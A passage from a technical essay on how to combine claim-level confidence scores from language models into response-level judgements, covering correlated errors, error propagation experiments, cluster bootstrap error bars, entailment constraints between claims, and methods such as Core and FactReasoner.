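| Ten at 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Falkmark's five claims | 0 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| A book of 200 at 0.99 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Dependence hardly matters in the first row because the chances of error add up to only 0.1. The individual claims in the last row are just as reliable, but there are so many that the bounds rule out almost nothing.

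King and colleagues prove these bounds for their graphs, and two of the rules they compared, the minimum and the lowest possible all-true probability, are the bounds themselves. They also give an exact rule that needs no independence:

$$P(T = 1) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(z_i = 1 \mid z_1 = \dots = z_{i-1} = 1)$$

Each factor is the probability that a claim is true given that all the earlier ones are. King and colleagues didn't use this rule because it would mean asking the model harder questions, and errors in its replies could make the result depend on the order of the claims.

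### A model of clustered errors

A simple model gives values between the bounds. Let each response have its own accuracy $\theta$, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Given $\theta$, the claims are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use the same construction for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If the distribution has parameters $a$ and $b$, the average accuracy $p$ and the correlation $r$ between two claims in a response are

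$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

The number of true claims then has a beta-binomial distribution, and the all-true probability is

$$P(T = 1) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{a+i}{a+b+i}$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.3$, $a$ is 2.1 and $b$ is about 0.23. The factors rise from 0.90 to 0.93, 0.95 and so on up to 0.98, because each true claim is further evidence that the model knows the subject. For ten claims, their product is 0.64, compared with 0.35 under independence. If a reader finds that one claim is false, the probability that each other claim is true drops from 0.9 to 0.63.

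For a response with 25 claims, the probability that all are true is 0.53 with this correlation and 0.07 without it. For 100 claims, the probabilities are 0.39 and 0.00003. Multiplying confidences as if the claims were independent could therefore make a long response look almost certain to contain an error when it has a fair chance of being entirely right.

The correlation and the average accuracy still don't determine the probability that every claim in a response is true, because that also depends on how accuracy is distributed across responses. In one case, 73% of responses are wholly true, and each claim in the rest has a 63% chance of being true. In another, 3% of responses are wholly false, and each claim in the rest has a 93% chance of being true. Both cases have an average accuracy of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.3, but the all-true probability for ten claims is 0.73 in the first and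 0.47 in the second. An estimate of $r$ therefore isn't enough to correct the product for clustering, which requires labelled responses that show how often whole responses are right.

### What clustering does to the true share

The expected true share doesn't depend on the correlation, but its spread does. The variance of a single label is $p(1-p)$, and the covariance of two labels is $r\,p(1-p)$. The sum of $n$ labels has $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the true share:

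$$\operatorname{Var}(T) = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

This formula needs only the correlation, not the beta distribution. The all-true probabilities in the table do assume the beta distribution.

| Correlation between claims | Expected true share | Standard deviation of true share | All-true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
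| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

*Ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being true.*

A response score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated for the true share in every row, but it predicts an individual response's true share less accurately as the correlation rises. Its expected squared error, which equals the variance of the true share, rises from 0.009 in the first row to 0.033 in the third. As responses get longer, the standard deviation shrinks towards 0 if the claims are independent, but it never falls below 0.16 if their correlation is 0.3. A model could express this uncertainty by reporting a full distribution for the true share instead of only the mean of the claim confidences.

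### Why average accuracy is a poor test for clustering

One test for clustered errors checks whether the share of wholly true responses exceeds the average claim accuracy raised to the $n$th power, where $n$ is the number of claims per response. This test can fail because claims differ in difficulty, and the product of unequal accuracies is always smaller than the product of the same number of copies of their average. If errors are independent, a response with nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.45 has a 0.28 probability of being wholly true, compared with 0.35 for a response with ten claims at 0.9. If clustering raised the first probability to 0.32, it would still be below 0.35, and the test would wrongly indicate that errors cluster less than they would by chance.

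More responses are wholly true than the average accuracy suggests when some responses are easier than others, but fewer are when some claims within every response are harder than others.

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, discuss industrial documents in which every item must be right. They note that $p^n$ assumes independence and suggest that the true figure can be lower when one mistake leads to a cascade of others. But a cascade by itself makes the true figure higher than $p^n$ when $p$ is the average accuracy. Suppose each of ten claims has a 90% chance of being true if all earlier claims are true and a 50% chance otherwise. The chance that all ten are true is still $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, because the cascade only affects responses that already contain an error. The cascade lowers the average accuracy to 76%, and $0.76^{10}$ is only 0.06.

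*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for trying the test. Its benchmark covers risk-of-bias assessment, in which experts judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. An assessor answers detailed questions in five areas, and fixed rules turn the answers into a risk rating for each area. The benchmark compares the model's direct rating of each area with the rating the rules produce from the model's own answers. This measures consistency rather than truth, but the arithmetic is the same. The table gives the average rate of agreement across the five areas, two predictions of how often the ratings would agree in all five, and how often they did.

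| Model | Average for one area | Average to the fifth power | Product of the five rates | Observed for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 78.7 | 30.1 | 26.4 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.1 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
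| Qwen3 32B | 51.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.5 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Baichuan M2 | 56.9 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Baichuan M3 | 72.6 | 20.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

*All figures in percent; the two predictions are calculated from the published rates.*

Seven of the ten models show some clustering of errors when the observed rate is compared with the product of the five area rates. For eight of the ten, the observed rate is below the average rate to the fifth power, which would suggest that errors occur together less often than chance would predict, but that comparison ignores large differences in difficulty between areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, for example, ranged from 58% to 99%. Most of the differences from the product are small enough to be chance, since the sampling error on a rate near 30% is almost two points for 626 assessments, and probably more here because they come from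 only 201 trials. DeepSeek, five points above the product, is the clearest case of clustering.

Huang, Tang and colleagues describe the low rates for whole assessments as an "Error Compounding Effect" in which mistakes propagate through the steps. At least across the five areas, independent errors are enough to explain the low rates. Multiplying Gemini 3.1 Pro's separate rates for the five areas gives 47.2%, close to the observed 46.8%.

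### Do early errors cause later ones in biographies?

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested propagation directly, using GPT-4o and the 183 people from FActScore. The researchers marked each claim in a biography as 1 if neither Wikipedia nor a web search supported it and 0 otherwise. They then calculated the autocorrelation of this series, which measures whether an error at one position goes with an error a fixed number of positions later. For neighbouring claims, where $x_t$ is the mark of claim $t$ and $N$ is the number of claims, it is

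$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}(x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+1} - \bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}(x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

The average was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to 0 at greater distances. Even the 0.1 is not necessarily due to errors propagating, because the splitter can break one bad sentence into several neighbouring false claims.

This result doesn't show that the errors in a biography are nearly independent. The formula subtracts $\bar{x}$, the error rate of that particular response, so $\rho_1$ doesn't reflect a model's tendency to make many errors about obscure people and few about famous ones. If every pair of claims in a response is equally correlated, the expected value of $\rho_1$ is $-1/N$ however strong the correlation, the same as for independent errors. The measure can detect errors that occur close together within a biography, but not whether some biographies have more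 errors than others.

The two kinds of clustering also have very different effects on the variance of the true share. If the correlation is 0.1 between neighbouring claims and fades quickly with distance, the variance rises by about a fifth. If it is 0.1 between every pair among 60 claims, the variance is almost seven times as large.

The researchers also altered the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows the share of claims that were supported when the biography began with the original sentence and when it began with the altered one.

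| Part of the biography | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The error barely affected the second sentence. This is better evidence against propagation than the autocorrelation, because both versions concern the same person, which holds the shared cause constant. But a wrong birthday is a mild change with few consequences for the rest of a life story, whereas a wrong profession might lead the model to invent a whole career.

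Accuracy fell with length. When the researchers asked for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims had support, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. To test whether the amount of preceding text caused the drop, they asked for a section on the person's early life followed by a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the accuracy of the second only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

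Changing topic partway through a text improved accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote two 400-word texts, one on early life and one on personal life, 82.5% of the claims were supported. When each text instead spent 200 words on each topic, 85.4% were supported. The total length and the topics were the same, but GPT-4o wrote less about one topic at a time. This supports the researchers' explanation that the model runs out of facts it knows. If so, later claims should have lower confidence, with no correction needed for earlier errors.

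### Strong propagation in the SALT benchmark

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found much stronger propagation in a different kind of task. Their benchmark, SALT, sets problems with a single correct answer that consists of many items, each of which a program can check. This avoids both the splitting of claims and the errors of a fact-checker. The main analysis covers more than 50 models and six tasks, with about 55,000 items in total:

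- In two mathematical tasks, the model multiplies matrices or computes a Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry from one matrix with an entry from the other.
- In the coding task, it predicts the output of a Python function.
- In the logic task, it works out which variables must be true or false.
- In the word task, it lists all the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order.
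- In the DNA task, it replaces each letter of a sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G.

The items depend on each other more in some of these tasks than in others. A logical deduction may depend on an earlier one, while each letter of the DNA answer depends on only one letter of the input.

Across all tasks, when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. This figure combines propagation, where early errors cause later ones, with the effect of difficulty, since a model will make errors both early and late on a problem that is hard for it. To separate the two, Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on the DNA task, where changing one letter of the answer doesn't change what the later letters should be. They took a model's partial answer, corrupted some correct letters or repaired some wrong ones, and had the same model write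 the next letter again. They then compared the new letter with the one it had written after the original partial answer.

| Part of the earlier answer that changed | Average effect of repairs | Average effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier answer | +12 points | −23 points |
| The last ten letters | +6 points | −24 points |

*Change in the probability that the next letter is right.*

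When Amit and colleagues separated the two effects statistically, the whole earlier answer mattered about twice as much as the last ten letters. Corruption hurt between two and almost seven times as much as repairs helped, depending on the comparison. Accuracy also fell with length when the share of correct letters stayed the same, but 95% of that decline came in the first 67 letters. The researchers didn't vary length experimentally, so this result is only an association.

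The contrast with biographies has several possible explanations. A biography draws on many separate facts, and getting a birthday wrong doesn't prevent a model from recalling where someone studied. In the DNA task, the model must keep its place in a long, monotonous sequence, perhaps by matching what it has written against the input, which is difficult if the earlier letters are wrong. Amit and colleagues could also alter much of the earlier answer, rather than a detail in one sentence. And the models were far less accurate to begin with, averaging 38% on the DNA task. Amit and colleagues caution that their random alterations may not have the same effect as a model's natural mistakes.

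*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in tasks with many turns. The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers inserted more errors into the record of earlier turns. Larger models also showed the effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In SALT, however, reasoning models made more errors after earlier errors, as other models did. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because SALT's comparison of the two kinds of model was observational, and hard problems could explain its result.

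These experiments may leave out part of the problem for agents. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments altered only the record. A real agent's mistake can also leave a wrong database entry or a broken file, which remains even if someone corrects the record.

Whether one error leads to others also affects how to use claim confidences. If an obscure subject caused the errors, fixing one claim leaves the others as doubtful as before. If the first error caused the rest, it may be better to correct it and have the model rewrite everything after it. The SALT results suggest that this would help in a task like DNA translation, though it would not undo all the harm from the original error, while the biography results suggest that it would help little.

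### Error bars on claim-level calibration

Clustering also makes calibration results less certain than the number of claims suggests. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that standard metrics treat claims as independent even when many come from one response. Suppose a study labels 5,000 claims from 200 responses, 25 from each, and finds that 80% are true. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 80% plus or minus 1.1 points. With a correlation of 0.2 within responses, the variance is larger by a factor of

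$$1 + (n-1)r = 1 + 24 \times 0.2 = 5.8$$

The interval is then plus or minus 2.7 points, and the 5,000 claims give as much precision as about 860 independent ones. Survey statisticians call this factor, which also appears in the variance of the true share, the design effect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for ordinary tests of language models with and without an adjustment for correlation between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The effect of this correlation therefore has to be measured for each test.

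The clustering that matters for calibration is in the gap between each claim's confidence and its label. This clustering is weaker when confidences reflect how well the model knows the subject. Its effect on each ECE bin also depends on how many claims from the same response fall into that bin. If a model gives nearly all its claims a confidence above 0.9, almost the full design effect applies to the top bin.

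Clustering also inflates the measured ECE, because it makes chance gaps between confidence and accuracy larger, and the absolute value counts gaps in either direction as error. For example, a perfectly calibrated method might give every claim a confidence of 0.8. In a study of 20 responses with 25 claims each, its measured ECE would average about 0.014 if the claims were independent, but about 0.034 if claims in the same response had a correlation of 0.2. In a small study, researchers could easily mistake the higher value for real miscalibration.

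The usual remedy is to resample whole responses, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A researcher draws 200 responses at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all the claims in each response drawn, and computes the ECE again. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses this method because the standard formula for clustered errors applies to averages, and some of its measures are not averages. The ECE is not an average either. Resampling individual claims would separate claims from the same response and make the interval too narrow.

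*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) applies the method to a calibration study with 2,000 decisions about 400 cases, keeping the five decisions about each case together. Intervals calculated this way can be only modestly wider. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a comparison of models' research ideas, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the models' usual ranking unchanged in all 10,000 repetitions.

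Resampling can't make up for a shortage of responses. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that the standard corrections need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that both ordinary and clustered standard errors give unreliable intervals when data are scarce. They recommend fitting a model in which each group has its own accuracy, as in the beta-binomial example. Checking a few claims from each of many responses is therefore usually a better use of a limited labeling budget than checking every claim from a few responses.

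The unit to resample may also need to be larger than a response. King and colleagues had three agents attempt the same tasks, so they resampled tasks and kept each task's attempts together. They computed the ECE of their graphs and of each alternative on the same resampled tasks, which removes the variation that both methods share. The graphs had the lower ECE in all 18 comparisons, and in 16 the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

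## Claims that entail, repeat or contradict one another

Estimating how strongly errors correlate takes labelled data. Logical ties between claims are easier to find, because a reader can see from the claims alone that "born in Lyon" entails "born in France". These ties limit which confidences can be right together, and they change what the product and the mean of the confidences measure.

### Three constraints on confidence

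If claim $A$ entails claim $B$, then $B$ is true in every case where $A$ is. If $A$ and $B$ contradict each other, at most one of them is true. The probabilities must therefore satisfy

$$P(A) \le P(B) \;\text{ if } A \text{ entails } B, \qquad P(A) + P(B) \le 1 \;\text{ if } A \text{ contradicts } B$$

For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.85 to a person being born in 1881 and 0.30 to the same person being born in 1883 has made a mistake, whatever the real birth year, because the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

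The third constraint applies when a conclusion $C$ follows from several premises together. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false, $U = 1 - P$. A conclusion that follows from its premises can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the reasoning behind the lower Fréchet bound applies here too:

$$U(C) \le \sum_i U(A_i)$$

If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, a conclusion they jointly entail has a probability of at least 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the theorem behind this lower bound to Patrick Suppes, who proved it in 1966, and describes the probability logic that Ernest Adams built on it. The bound can't be improved in general if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them.

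A refined version counts a premise for less if the argument can do without it. Each uncertainty is divided by the size of the smallest set of premises that contains that premise and whose removal breaks the argument. This is useful for the threshold target. Take ten claims at 0.9 and the conclusion that at least eight of them are true. The argument breaks only if we remove three claims, so each uncertainty counts for a third:

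$$U(\text{at least eight true}) \le \tfrac{1}{3}(10 \times 0.1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

So the probability that at least eight of the ten claims are true is 0.67 or more, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. The corresponding lower bound for all ten being true was 0.

### One birthplace counted three times

Suppose a biography yields the claims "born in Lyon", "born in France" and "born in Europe", with correct confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Each claim entails the next, so only four combinations of true and false are possible.

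| Actual birthplace | Probability | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.80 | 3 of 3 |
| Elsewhere in France | 0.10 | 2 of 3 |
| Elsewhere in Europe | 0.05 | 1 of 3 |
| Outside Europe | 0.05 | 0 of 3 |

The product of the three confidences is 0.68, but the probability that all three claims are true is 0.80, because the other two are true whenever the first is. Dropping the entailed claims before multiplying fixes this.

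The mean is 0.88, which is the correct expected true share for these three claims. But the biography contains only one independent fact, and a splitter that returned only "born in Lyon" would give an expected true share of 0.80. The one advantage of the longer list is that it gives partial credit to a model that gets the country right and the city wrong, but it also counts the birthplace three times. If the biography also names an occupation with a confidence of 0.5, the mean is 0.79 with the full list and 0.65 with one claim per fact.

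Contradictory claims make the product of the confidences too high. If a response gives a birth year of 1881 in one place and 1883 in another, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, the product is 0.24, but the probability that both are true is 0. The mean confidence is 0.5, which equals the share of true claims if one of the years is right, so the response score would be perfect despite the contradiction.

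### Calibrated scores that break the constraints

Pooled calibration doesn't guarantee that confidences obey these constraints. Suppose a data set contains many pairs in which a claim at 0.8 entails a claim at 0.7, and both are true 75% of the time. Suppose it also contains as many other claims at each level as there are pairs. If the other claims are true 85% of the time at 0.8 and 65% of the time at 0.7, both levels are calibrated, even though every pair gives a claim more confidence than the claim it entails.

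| Claims | Confidence | True |
|---|---|---|
| Entailing claims | 0.8 | 75% |
| Other claims at this level | 0.8 | 85% |
| Entailed claims | 0.7 | 75% |
| Other claims at this level | 0.7 | 65% |

Overall, 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true and 70% of those scored 0.7 are true, so the ECE is 0. Yet in every pair, the claim that must be at least as probable as the other has the lower score.

We can repair such a pair without any labels. Let the entailing claim have score $a$ and label $x$, and let the entailed claim have a lower score $b$ and label $y$. Replacing both scores with their average $m$ lowers the total squared error by

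$$(a-x)^2 + (b-y)^2 - (m-x)^2 - (m-y)^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2} + (a-b)(y-x)$$

Entailment means that $y$ is never less than $x$, so the second term is never negative, and the error falls whichever claims turn out to be true. Here the repair changes both scores to 0.75, which lowers the Brier score of the whole data set from 0.1850 to 0.1838. But it raises the ECE from 0 to 0.025, because the errors on the other claims are no longer cancelled out. Someone who chose between the two sets of scores by ECE would therefore keep the original scores, even though the repair always reduces the error.

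Agreement scores mostly avoid the problem. A resampled biography that supports "born in Lyon" also supports "born in France", so if the judge applies this consistently, "born in France" can't score lower. This also holds for the variant that ignores responses that neither support nor contradict the claim. It isn't guaranteed for P(True) or stated ratings when each claim is scored in a separate call to the model.

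### How Core selects claims

The extra claims in the Lyon example raised the expected true share from 0.80 to 0.88 without adding information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* how much such claims can raise a score. They trained two small models, Mistral 7B and GPT-2, to write biographies full of obvious facts or of the same easy facts in different words. They then scored the biographies with and without Core, their method for selecting claims.

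| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

*Scores in percent.*

GPT-2, a 2019 model, contains very little information about most people, but it scored 28 points higher with obvious facts than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. It scored poorly with repetition, perhaps because a model must first produce at least one correct fact about a person to repeat.

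Core works between the splitter and the fact-checker. It gives each claim a weight $w_i$ and chooses the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. With $x_i = 1$ for a chosen claim and 0 otherwise, the problem is

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ or } j \text{ entails the other}$$

A further condition requires a set fraction of the chosen claims to follow from the text they came from, since splitters sometimes invent claims.

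The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts about the subject, such as that the subject is a person. It is the negative logarithm of the claim's probability given those facts. If the three birthplace claims have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 for an arbitrary person, their weights are 9.2, 4.6 and 2.3. Each pair conflicts, so Core keeps only "born in Lyon", and the expected score is 0.80. "This is a person" has a weight near 0, and subtracting a small constant from every weight excludes it.

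Core gives no partial credit, so a biography that says someone born in Marseille was born in Lyon scores 0 on the birthplace instead of 2/3. It also depends on a small model to detect entailment. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83% to 71%, and it is hard to know how much of that drop came from removing padding and how much from the entailment model's mistakes.

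Jiang and colleagues select claims to compute a factuality score, but their selection would also affect a calibration test because it favours specific claims over safe ones. If a model is underconfident about safe claims and overconfident about specific ones, these errors can cancel out when all the claims are pooled. After selection, mostly the overconfident claims remain.

### How much the splitter matters

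Finer splitting doesn't always raise the score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, through seven splitting methods. The average FActScore was 24.1% for a method that builds claims from a grammatical parse, which can produce items like "Rights are civil", and between 33.0% and 35.3% for the other six. Of those six, the coarsest produced 20.2 claims per biography and the finest 43.5, yet both gave 33.0%. The effect of finer splitting depends on whether the additional claims are easier to get right than the ones they came from.

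The parse-based method also ranked GPT-4 third, while the other six methods ranked it first. The splitters introduced some of the apparent errors, since average scores rose by 2.5 to 4.2 points when Wanner and colleagues removed claims that the original sentence didn't support.

Scoring whole sentences instead of claims makes a larger difference, because one false claim makes a sentence false. In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were true, but only 46% of the sentences were. A constant confidence of 0.72 would have an ECE of 0 for the claims and 0.26 for the sentences. The actual confidence scores also tended to be less well calibrated for sentences, apart from a few badly calibrated graph scorers, which work only on claims.

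Making claims self-contained can itself create repetition. If a splitter rewrites "She discovered a moss" as "Runa Falkmark, a Swedish botanist, discovered a moss", the fact-checker may check her profession again with every claim. *DnDScore* (2024) warns that such repeated context inflates the factuality score. It proposes showing the checker both the short claim and the longer version, and specifying that only the short one is to be checked.

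Even the same splitter may extract different claims from the same response on different runs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore, an automatic measure that extracts only checkable claims, twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. VeriScore also credits true claims that repeat others or have nothing to do with the prompt. For models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests. These drops are probably too large, because the relevance filter was right about only 55% of the removed claims on which two human annotators agreed.

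The splitter also affects the labels a calibration study relies on. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared fact-checkers on whole texts and on texts split into claims. On sentences from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. They attribute this to a trade-off in which smaller claims are easier to check, but each additional claim adds another chance of a bad split or bad evidence. Their use of the harmonic mean to combine claim scores may also contribute to the drop, because one wrongly low score can greatly reduce the mean.

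Each piece of a split claim also needs evidence that fits it. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised the F1 of the verdicts by 0.06 on one data set when each piece had its own evidence. Splitting made almost no difference there when the pieces shared the original claim's evidence, and on another data set splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) finds that a checker's confidence tracks its accuracy across different degrees of splitting, and uses that confidence to decide how far to split.

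### FactReasoner

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) uses logical relations to calculate the probability that each claim is true, instead of asking a model for a verdict. The method splits a response into claims, makes each one self-contained and retrieves passages for it. Each claim and each passage becomes a true-or-false node in a graph. Before comparing them, the method assigns each claim a probability of 0.5. It assigns each passage 0.99, on the assumption that the source is reliable.

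A language model then classifies whether a passage entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The probability $p$ of that classification sets the weights on the link.

| Passage | Claim | Weight if the passage entails the claim | Weight if it contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| true | false | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| false | true or false | $p$ | $p$ |

Each assignment of true or false to all the nodes has a probability proportional to the product of its weights and starting probabilities. The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the assignments in which it is true. Large graphs have too many assignments to list, so the software approximates the sum.

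In one of their examples, one passage entails a claim with $p = 0.8$ and another contradicts it with $p = 0.9$. If the claim is true, the first passage contributes 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the second contributes 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108. If the claim is false, the contributions are 0.206 and 0.9. The starting probability of 0.5 cancels, so

$$P(\text{claim}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.108}{0.8 \times 0.108 + 0.206 \times 0.9} = 0.32$$

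A third passage that contradicts the second one raises this to 0.59, even though it has no direct bearing on the claim.

Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. The first links each claim only to the passages retrieved for it, the second links each claim to the passages retrieved for all claims, and the third also links passages to one another. They counted a claim as supported if its probability exceeded 0.5. F1 measures how well a method found the supported claims, and the last column gives the average gap between the estimated share of true claims and the share based on human labels.

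| Method, with Llama 3.1 70B | F1 | Error in true share |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Each claim with its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Each claim with all passages | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| All passages, with links between them | 0.83 | 0.11 |

When the graph used only each claim's own passages, it did no better than the prompt. The improvement came with the additional evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that the probabilistic reasoning helped by itself. Links between passages added nothing, because most of the passages they connected were equivalent. The method also needs a capable model to judge the relations, since the F1 of the second version fell to 0.53 with a small one. For 31 claims with three different passages each, it requires 2,883 comparisons, while the prompt requires 31 calls.

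No version has links between claims, so a claim can get a higher probability than another claim it entails. Suppose a passage entails "born in Lyon" with $p = 0.9$, and the model misses the passage's relation to "born in France". The first claim gets 0.89 and the second stays at 0.50. An entailment link between the claims, with $p = 0.99$, would change these to 0.81 and 0.90. Comparing every claim with every passage makes such a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

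The graph can also count the same evidence twice. One passage that entails a claim with $p = 0.8$ gives the claim a probability of 0.80, and two such passages give 0.94, even if one website copied its passage from the other. The method removes duplicate passages, but it would keep a paraphrase. Linking the two passages as equivalent wouldn't help much, because the link makes them true or false together without reducing their combined weight. Marinescu and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score for the claim probabilities, so it is unclear whether claims assigned a probability of 0.94 are true 94% of the time.

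### Confidence given the premises and confidence outright

When one claim rests on another, "how confident?" has two possible meanings. A step in a calculation may follow from the previous line with near certainty and still be false because that line is wrong. If $S$ is the premise and $C$ the conclusion, the two figures are related by

$$P(C) = P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \text{not } S)\,\bigl(1 - P(S)\bigr)$$

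Suppose a step has a 0.99 probability of being correct if the earlier work is right and a 0.05 probability if it is wrong. If the earlier work has a 0.6 probability of being right, the step's unconditional probability is only 0.61. In biographies, the difference between the conditional and unconditional probabilities is often smaller. If Falkmark taught at Lund, she certainly taught in Sweden. Suppose the claim that she taught at Lund has a confidence of 0.70, and there is an 80% chance that she taught elsewhere in Sweden if not at Lund. The unconditional probability that she taught in Sweden is then 0.94. She actually taught in Stockholm, so the conclusion is true even though the premise is false.

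Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, argue that reasoning steps should be judged in context. They require each claim to be deducible from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it, and they use this requirement to filter solutions without removing claims that the remaining ones depend on. A true claim can therefore fail if the model derived it from a false one.

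The two kinds of confidence, in whether a step follows and in whether it is true, therefore need different labels and different aggregation rules. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.95 given that all the earlier ones are true, the product, 0.60, is the exact probability that all ten are true. But the mean, 0.95, is not the expected share of true steps. If one wrong step makes every later step wrong, the outright probabilities fall from 0.95 for the first step to 0.60 for the last, so the expected share is their average, 0.76. A rating of a finished claim by itself is naturally an outright confidence, but a number that a model writes beside a step as it works could be either kind unless the prompt specifies which.

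## Filtering claims and guaranteeing what remains

A system can also use claim confidences to edit a response, by deleting the claims that score below a threshold and having a language model rewrite the response from the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, Falkmark's biography keeps her profession, birthplace and birth year. Filtering removes the false claim about Lund, which raises the share of true claims from 4/5 to 1, but it also removes the true claim that she discovered the moss.

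Bouchard and colleagues tried this at thresholds that removed between 10% and 90% of the claims. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the fraction of true claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. Accuracy also improved for the other four models and on the science and geography questions, though by varying amounts. For every 100 claims in the biographies, the results are roughly as follows.

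| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 28 |
| Kept | 45 | 5 |
| Removed | 27 | 23 |

More than half of the removed claims were true. Removing 50 claims at random would have removed 36 true ones, and a perfect ranking would still have removed 22, so the scores achieved a fair part of the improvement possible at this threshold. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text also sounds more certain than the original, because filtering removes doubtful claims instead of marking them. Their software therefore returns the original response and every claim's score along with the edited version.

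At an accuracy of 0.90, many responses still contain an error. The biographies had about 25 claims each, so about 12 remain after filtering. If errors among them were independent, only 28% of the filtered biographies would be entirely true. The threshold also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on the next batch of responses.

### Conformal factuality step by step

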